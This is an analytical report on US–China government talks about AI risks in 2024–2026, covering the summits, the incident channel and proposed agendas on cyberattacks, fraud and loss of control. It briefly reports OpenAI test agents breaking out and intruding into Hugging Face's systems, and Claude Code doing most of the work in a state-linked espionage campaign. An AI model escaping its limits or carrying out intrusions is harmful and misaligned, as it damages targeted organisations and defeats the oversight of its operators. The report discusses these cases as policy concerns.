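# US–China talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control

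## How the US–China talks on AI began and what they have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on and off since 2024. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a standing line each government can use to warn or question the other when something goes wrong. Neither government has published an agenda for the dialogue. Possible subjects include AI-enabled cyberattacks (intrusions or disruptions in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work), AI-enabled fraud (deception for gain that relies on AI) and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system).

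Diplomats call official talks between government representatives Track 1, and unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and company staff Track 2. Unofficial talks that serving officials attend in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5. After official talks, each government normally publishes its own account, called a readout, which the other side does not have to approve. Much of the public record of the US–China talks on AI consists of readouts, and some of it consists only of what one American official told an audience or a television channel.

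### Geneva, the nuclear statement and the two-year gap

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech news site Centrum.cz recalled this precedent in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* when the subject of military AI returned two years later.

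The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents the nuclear statement as a product of the Geneva meeting. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, since the statement came six months later and the presidents met in between. The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves open how far AI may assist with the warnings, analysis and communications on which a leader would base that decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He has proposed that the two countries work out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk, and bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia.

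After 2024, the two governments did not formally discuss the risks of AI again until 2026, according to the same newsletter, although Chinese scholars and former officials publicly called for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference a month later.

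### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had had a constructive exchange on AI and had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no details of scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He said their purpose was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, meaning groups and individuals outside any government. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. His language also covered how the two countries build models, while Bessent's concern was who obtains them.

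The American written record of that summit has less on this point. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 17 May, opens with the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which both governments have used since. *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, a news agency summary published by the Hindustan Times, covers topics from Iran and rare earths to Boeing aircraft and beef, but not AI. A summary may leave items out, so this is weak evidence that the fact sheet omits AI. Still, the public basis of the dialogue in May seems to have been a Chinese announcement and Bessent's spoken remarks.

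In the same week, Chinese analysts had begun to suggest what the talks might cover. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The essay warned that loss of control could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social domains, and argued that only China and the United States had the means to bring other countries into an effective framework.

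### A summer without a meeting

Bessent had said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July, but China never confirmed that timetable. In the week before the September summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*) that the two sides were supposed to have held at least one dialogue meeting by then, and that this now looked "entirely unlikely".

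Advances in AI had meanwhile given the governments more to discuss. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, had become much more useful in January, when models began to master coding. In July, during a test, some 700 agents at the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know the agents had got out until Hugging Face alerted it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said Beijing was watching such incidents very closely, and noted that Xi had named loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech that month. The week before the summit, China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. One American official thought the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

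Others read the Chinese statements more sceptically. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepted that the Party would dislike an AI that undermined its rule, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated international solution, especially while it believed it was behind. Within the Trump administration, officials disagreed over whether to negotiate at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Trump called the growing concern about AI dangers a "hoax" that week. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of fearmongering. Kennedy thought a lack of guardrails probably suited both presidents.

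### The two texts of September

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the talks that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a different emphasis in its account of the talks on 24 September, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), in which Xi proposes that the two sides continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, and insists that people must keep AI under their control.

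Two documents, one from each government, set out the agreement. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and The Korea Times quoted its AI clauses in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a numbered list whose seventh item concerns AI.

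| Point | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
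| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No item on terminology; "AI" throughout |

The clauses on purpose and on the channel match word for word, apart from the name of the technology. The negotiators probably settled this wording together, since the two documents differ elsewhere. The American one, which Tulsa Today reprinted in large part as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records that Trump advocated arms control negotiations with both Russia and China, while the Chinese list includes nothing similar. The documents also differ slightly on the date, and only the American wording would have allowed an October meeting.

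Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's official name for what is generally called AI. Trump says he prefers it because the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and that all American documents will use the new term. The White House claims that both leaders agreed to use it, but a Chinese text does not. Xi may have accepted that the Americans would say "SI", or the White House may have overstated what he accepted. The published wording is consistent with either explanation.

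The difference could cause trouble for whoever drafts the next document. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people across all tasks, and current systems are not close to that. The administration plainly means something wider, and the matching Chinese clause, which has "AI" in the same place, supports that reading. A report by VOA, the American broadcaster, uses "SI" for the AI that armies already use, but it also quotes an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about a future superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans. If an official took "SI incident" in Wang's sense, no incident so far would qualify for the channel.

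Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. The two countries' armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

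### Whether officials have met separately on AI

Both September texts announce the establishment of a dialogue and then refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. According to Berkowitz, Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials on the weekend before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua that China Daily carried on 21 September, placed these exchanges within the consultations on economic and trade issues.

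*中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins"), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, went further and described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue, chaired jointly by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Officials therefore did discuss AI in September separately from the two presidents. Whether this was a separate session is partly a matter of labels, because it took place within trade talks led by the same two men, and only UDN calls it the first round. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter was still asking the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, published by Wallstreetcn, reports that ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department.

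The evidence for November is weaker. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. UDN instead reported that officials were due to hold a further round on 27 November, and that the two teams had been preparing the agenda and the list of participants online and in person. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, partly supports UDN. It appeared on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, and still gave November as the date set for the next dialogue. This suggests that the Shenzhen meeting was not the promised exchange. But UDN and Caixin both describe a plan, and neither confirms that officials met on the 27th.

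### Shenzhen, 19 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Treasury released the text as prepared for delivery (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). In passages quoted by The Straits Times (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries. These are one government's expectations, and the September texts do not mention testing.

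Six days later the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports, drawing on Xinhua, that Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. He also said that cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had brought results and could go deeper, but he treated it as a law enforcement matter, alongside counternarcotics and the repatriation of illegal immigrants. The account does not mention military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout also contained no specific limits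 on military systems, according to Centrum.cz.

The account of a military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Asia, that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He ranked this among the major achievements of the trip. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent is a cabinet member who had travelled with the president, so his oral account is real evidence that the subject came up and that the Americans believed they had an understanding. It is poor evidence of the exact terms, and his wording changed within a single interview. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and later that "no major military operation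 should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these commitments would apply even to a drone selecting one target among many, while the second would allow machines to choose every target once a general had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz also asked whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 nuclear statement is much narrower, but it identifies a specific decision and who must make it.

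Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, nevertheless thought the understanding was useful. He told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an opponent, and that without defined limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. He also thought there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and that governments should develop them before an accident forces them to.

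The Shenzhen meeting did not soften the American position on rivalry or regulation. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump told the APEC summit that AI was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it", and he rejected any form of what he called globalist regulation.

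### Towards the Miami summit

Relations were tense but stable at the end of November. On 24 November, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new chip rules before deciding whether to retaliate, as The Straits Times reported in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If Xi does, it would be their fourth meeting in a year.

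No published text found so far lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control together as an agreed agenda. Each has come up separately. Xi repeatedly raises human control of AI and treats online fraud as a matter for police cooperation, while Bessent raised cyberattacks as a complaint about Chinese models. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, grouped the three in a proposal published during the Beijing summit in May, but neither government has publicly adopted it.

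## Choosing which threats to discuss

*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), a short essay published in China Daily on 14 May, names the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command as subjects alongside cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. The list mixes different kinds of item. Critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, is a target, while nuclear command is an area where armed forces might use AI. Cai doesn't rank the items or explain why she chose them, and her use of "such as" leaves the list open. She warns that AI agents, automated hacking tools and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) could give small groups destructive powers that only states once had, and that both countries would be targets.

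Cai wants any cooperation to follow three principles: reciprocity, boundaries and openness. Under reciprocity, the two sides would exchange views on how to classify risks, report incidents, test models and detect deepfakes, and neither would set the standards for the other. China would not accept American test results as an international standard or allow intrusive audits of its models. Bessent described something close to what Cai rejects when he said in May that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In his speech of 10 November, he spoke of exchanging good practice, which is closer to Cai's position.

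Cai lists the threats under the second principle, boundaries. She wants talks on high-risk subjects, but she doesn't want security to become a reason for restricting civilian AI, cloud services, scientific exchange, the movement of skilled people or open-source models. Specialists call most of these models open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. The November US rules on remote access to chips restrict the kind of cloud service she wanted to protect.

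Openness means involving parties other than the United States and China. Cai wants the United Nations, technical standards bodies and groupings such as BRICS to have a role, and developing countries to help write the rules. The two governments could therefore start work on a threat by themselves, but in her view they shouldn't set the rules for others.

### How other proposals differ

That same week, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chose two subjects, the use of AI in cyberattacks and its use in making biological weapons. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) takes both from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. By September she had a longer list. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026)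 adopts the safety report's three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. She still starts with cyberattacks and biology, but adds AI-enabled fraud as something the two governments could fight together. On cyberattacks, she suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities and agreement on which infrastructure deserves protection.

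Her colleague Sun Chenghao begins with nuclear weapons in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). He would build on the 2024 statement about human control, but he advises against rushing into substantive military talks because neither side will be open about its most sensitive systems. Outside the military field, he lists loss of control, false model outputs, biosecurity, terrorist use of AI and the damage deepfakes do to social trust, but he does not name cyberattacks or fraud.

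In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) propose a short list of problems that engineers can work on: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could cripple infrastructure. They contrast this with the industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal that the governments draw red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. They think that is too much for the next phase, because red lines need a minimum of trust, which the two sides would first have to build by exchanging information.

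Bessent's description of the subject has varied. In May he wanted a protocol on best practices to keep models from non-state actors, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) reports that he named two risks, weaponization and runaway AI. In September he proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and said he wanted a common view of goals and threats, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

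| Proposal | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Loss of control | Biological misuse | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Xiao, May | Yes | No | In part: malfunction mistaken for attack | Yes | No |
| Xiao, September | Yes | Yes | Yes, as malfunction | Yes | No |
| Sun, May | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July | Yes | No | In part: reliability failures | Yes | No |
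| Triolo | Yes | No | In part: autonomous military escalation | Yes | No |
| Bessent, May to November | In part: "weaponization" | No | Yes, as runaway AI | No | In part: people in military decisions |

Only Cai and Xiao name fraud, Xiao in her September article. Another Chinese commentator, whom China Daily identifies as Teng, lists "AI-enabled cybercrime", which may include it. The Americans don't name fraud in any of their proposals, possibly because they see it as ordinary crime, much less dangerous than the threats that brought the two governments together. Xi also treats it as police work. The difference isn't clearly national, since Sun leaves fraud out too.

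The most conspicuous gap in Cai's list is biological misuse, which every other scholar or analyst in the table includes. Kyle Chan explains the concern in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. AI tools can help design or modify a pathogen, guide an amateur through obtaining the materials, and help an attacker spread the pathogen, which is otherwise a key obstacle. Proposals to discuss both cyberattacks and biology also predate the current models. In early 2024, before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* recommended talks on attacks against hospitals, dams and power grids, on dangerous pathogens and on deepfakes.

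### Why misuse by non-state actors often comes first

Bessent, Xiao and Chan all begin with criminals, terrorists and other private groups. This focus appeals to diplomats because neither government has to limit itself. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays, argues that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties, and that this leaves each country free to develop its own AI. Both countries are also possible victims. Chan makes a practical case for cooperation, since if only one country tightens its safeguards, attackers will move to the other country's models, which he calls "safety arbitrage". He notes that the two governments have shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and narcotics before.

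The category is hard to apply in practice. When an attack begins, the victim often doesn't know who is behind it, so officials can't be sure they are dealing with a non-state actor. Chan himself describes a group disguising an attack to look as though it came from the other country. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, points out that models, data, cloud services and people move freely between official and private hands. Loss of control also fits the category poorly, because an AI agent that escapes its test environment may have no malicious person behind it.

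Bessent's version also faces an obvious obstacle if its purpose is to stop private groups from obtaining powerful models, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this apparently neutral aim quickly leads to a demand that China change how its companies release their models. Chan's version avoids some of this by focusing on what models will help users do and on sharing information about people who try to misuse them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

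Zheng doubts that two countries alone can contain the problem. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling scarce materials, but AI has no equivalent they could guard as closely. He therefore wants any bilateral understanding to lead to a wider one, as Cai's principle of openness also requires.

### What the two countries' own documents have in common

The lists above record individual writers' preferences. A more systematic approach is to examine what each country's institutions already worry about. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The documents included regulations, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. The researchers left out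 international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

The researchers read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation each one discussed. They then rated how far the two countries agreed in each category. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it agreed partly but with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. Two authors graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate a statistical measure of how consistently different readers applied the categories.

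| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance (selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; models that are hard to explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
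| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability |

Strong agreement is thus mostly on product safety rather than the subjects on Cai's list. Cyberattacks and loss of control fall under "dangerous capabilities", a category graded as moderate overall, though agreement varies a good deal within it. The researchers found quite strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese safety standard that mentioned such weapons dropped the reference in a later draft. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, grouped with gambling and pornography. The American documents focused instead on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. On cyberattacks, a Chinese standard recognised that AI could write malware, while one American order specifically addressed the risk of improving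 rival countries' capabilities. Chinese documents contained only some evidence of concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control. Fraud was not one of the risk categories, so the study can't show whether the two countries agree about it.

The researchers therefore recommend that official talks cover the spread of advanced AI to non-state actors and tests for capabilities relevant to national security. They would leave reliability to technical standards bodies and the labelling of AI-generated material to industry groups.

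The makeup of the sample weakens the comparison. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. Some of the agreement is therefore between the White House and firms such as Alibaba or Tencent. Siddiqui and colleagues also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Their finding on loss of control now looks out of date, given how often Xi has raised the subject in 2026. Leaving out international texts also affected that finding. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes one such text, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both governments signed and which warned of deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control.

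### Five tests for a topic

Shared concern about a threat doesn't by itself make it a suitable subject for talks. Siddiqui and colleagues say that the areas of common ground may not be the ones where dialogue would be most valuable. Five practical questions help to narrow the choice.

A threat is better suited to the talks if both countries are exposed to it, because if only one is, it will be asking the other for a favour. It also helps if neither government gains much from the harm, since one that does has a reason to talk without changing anything. Officials should be able to discuss the subject without revealing much of military value, and each country should have an agency able to act on what the talks produce. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that weak bureaucratic capacity may hold the dialogue back sooner than mistrust does. Finally, each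 side should be able to observe whether anything has improved. Michael O'Hanlon, in the Brookings collection, warns that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes ordinary weapons easier to monitor.

The tests and the grades below are the author's judgement. "Good" means that the subject suits talks on that point.

| Topic | Both exposed | Neither gains much | Little of military value revealed | Agency able to act | Progress observable |
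|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Good: banks, grids and hospitals in both countries are targets | Poor: both governments also hack | Poor: knowledge of a software flaw serves attackers too | Partial: cyber agencies exist, but mandates overlap | Partial: warnings can be counted, secret operations can't |
| AI-enabled fraud | Good: criminals have victims in both | Good: the money goes to criminals | Good: most case files concern accounts and suspects | Good: police already cooperate on online fraud | Partial: arrests are visible, the part AI played is often unclear |
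| Loss of control | Good: both build advanced agents, and networks cross borders | Good: an AI that its owner can't stop is of little use | Partial: a failure report can reveal what a model can do | Poor: companies hold most of the knowledge | Partial: drills and notices are visible, but serious failures are rare |
| Biological misuse | Good: epidemics cross borders | Good: an attacker can't confine an epidemic to one country | Partial: test methods are safer to share than detailed results | Partial: health, science and security bodies each have a share | Partial: screening rules are visible, laboratory work isn't |
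| Nuclear command | Good: a mistaken launch threatens both | Good: neither wants an accidental war | Poor: details expose warning and command systems | Good: the armed forces run these systems | Poor: outsiders can't inspect the software |

Fraud does best on these tests, but they measure how easy a subject is to discuss, not how many people it could harm. A government that weighed the possible number of deaths would put biological misuse first. Xiao thinks the protection of children and the effects of AI on employment may be the least sensitive subjects and therefore a good way to show goodwill. Success on those subjects or on fraud would show that the two bureaucracies can work together, but it would be little evidence that they could discuss an AI agent that had escaped from a leading laboratory.

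Some grades change if the governments narrow the topic. If they discussed only criminal attacks on hospitals, neither would have much to lose, and cyberattacks would get a higher grade on the second test. The grade on the third would stay low, because the details that help a hospital repair its software also help someone break in. Nuclear command is manageable to discuss as a principle, as the 2024 statement showed, but becomes harder with each detail. The main difficulty for loss of control is the fourth test. Companies and researchers understand the systems, while governments have the authority to respond, a problem Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Each government can narrow that gap without the other's consent, by hiring and by working with the companies.

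A first agenda could therefore pair a threat that police can start working on right away, such as fraud, with a more dangerous one that neither side wants, such as biological misuse or loss of control. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier US–China arrangements, including the one on military safety at sea, that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Five topics would probably be too many for a first meeting.

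### Whether the technology disputes can stay outside

Disputes over American export controls, open-weight models and distillation could crowd out everything else. The export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a common technique, but American officials and companies suspect Chinese firms of using it to copy American models without permission. Xiao recounts that the distillation dispute grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came unexpectedly close to the best American models. Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

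MacCarthy and Schonander want the safety talks to exclude these disputes. They think the 2024 Geneva talks were disappointing partly because the discussion moved from AI risks to politics and trade. They also oppose trading looser US chip controls for Chinese limits on open-weight models, because they think each country should adopt safety measures for their domestic benefits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours much tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should exclude them. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), would start with how to test models for extreme risks, where both countries' methods are still immature.

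MacCarthy and Schonander say engineers from both countries could discuss how to keep safeguards working after a stranger has downloaded and altered an open-weight model, which nobody yet knows how to do. They would leave out pressure on China to stop publishing such models. Beijing would take it as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the Trump administration itself encourages American companies to release open models. They would also leave out Chinese access to the strongest American models, which Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software, but it included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

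The opposing argument is that these disputes will enter the talks whatever the agenda. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, an article on what the governments should discuss after Geneva, observed that official talks tend to stall on restrictions and sanctions. They considered it contradictory for Washington to seek cooperation on AI safety while trying to suppress Chinese technology. The Townhall writer, who supports Trump's policy, met Chinese advisers and laboratory directors and heard the same complaints in the same order: export controls, limits on remote computing and the blacklisting of companies. They asked to talk about managing risk only after raising these complaints. American critics also have grievances, and Triolo's list includes model theft.

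Security threats and commercial disputes do overlap in part. Discussing the theft of model parameters by criminals, as Siddiqui and colleagues recommend, comes close to discussing whether Chinese companies copy American models. The same officials also handle both AI and trade, since Bessent and He Lifeng took up AI in their trade consultations.

Those consultations offer some evidence for separation. Infostart, citing Reuters, reports that the two sides did not discuss American controls on advanced chips or chip-making equipment on 20 September. The November chip rules were a harder test, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that departments under Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who both sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, had helped draft the rules. Even so, Beijing promised greater cooperation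 on AI in its readout.

The US and Chinese presidents can maintain a general promise of cooperation during a chip dispute more easily than officials can keep the dispute out of a working meeting, where they have to hand over information and may suspect that the other side will use it to justify the next restriction. Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. This modest precaution wouldn't require either government to abandon its policy, but the United States did not take it in November.

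## AI-enabled cyberattacks when both governments also hack

Washington appears to have put AI-enabled cyberattacks first when it prepared for the September summit. Stan (2026), in *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, relayed a Nikkei report that they topped the American list, while Beijing wanted to revisit the controls on advanced chips. Reuters reported that the United States hoped to cooperate on monitoring such attacks and worried that a Chinese company might build a model with Mythos's hacking capabilities (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, The Korea Times). Nikkei and Reuters both relied on anonymous sources.

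China's spy chief, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, also warned in his article before the summit that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier and cheaper. Mint reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of the danger.

Chen's own ministry is one of the agencies that Western governments accuse of hacking them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also breaks into foreign networks as part of its work. When Fox News asked Trump about Chinese espionage in December, he said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought the Americans were better at it, as Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported.

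Cyberattacks are harder to discuss than fraud or an epidemic because both governments also carry them out. The officials who understand intrusions best often work alongside the people who carry them out. If American officials explain how they traced an attack, Chinese hackers learn what to change next time. If the two governments agree to give up some kind of attack, each has to order its intelligence services to stop doing something useful and trust that the other has done the same.

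### What each side can show

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of AI use in a suspected state operation. It describes a group that the AI company calls GTG-1002 and identifies as sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

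People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators had to check Claude's reports because they sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

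NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports findings from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. TeamT5 says groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. They favour the open-weight models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap to run and have weak safeguards. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack using the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for them. The same article describes a Chinese firm of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups and used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Chinese operations therefore also use American models, even though Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services.

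American officials have made a broader accusation that doesn't depend on AI. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they attributed to a group called QTFY. The Blaze's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column that argues for stronger defences, recounts the prosecutors' case that QTFY's members worked for a company in Nanjing that sold hacking services to the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese armed forces. The court records list NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, hospitals and power companies among the targets. According to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over 'state-sponsored' charges* (2026), the department issued a revised statement two days after the announcement, clarifying that the prominent organisations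 it had named were targets, so the hackers did not necessarily get in.

China answered on 27 August with an accusation of its own. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and had placed tools there so that it could disrupt the centre later. The Ministry of State Security first announced this accusation in October 2025 (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). Lin complained that Washington had never responded. He also called on both countries, "as major cyber powers", to take the lead in observing international rules (Global Times, 2026, *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*). In Chinese official language, "major cyber power" can simply mean a country with a large internet, so using it is not an admission of hacking.

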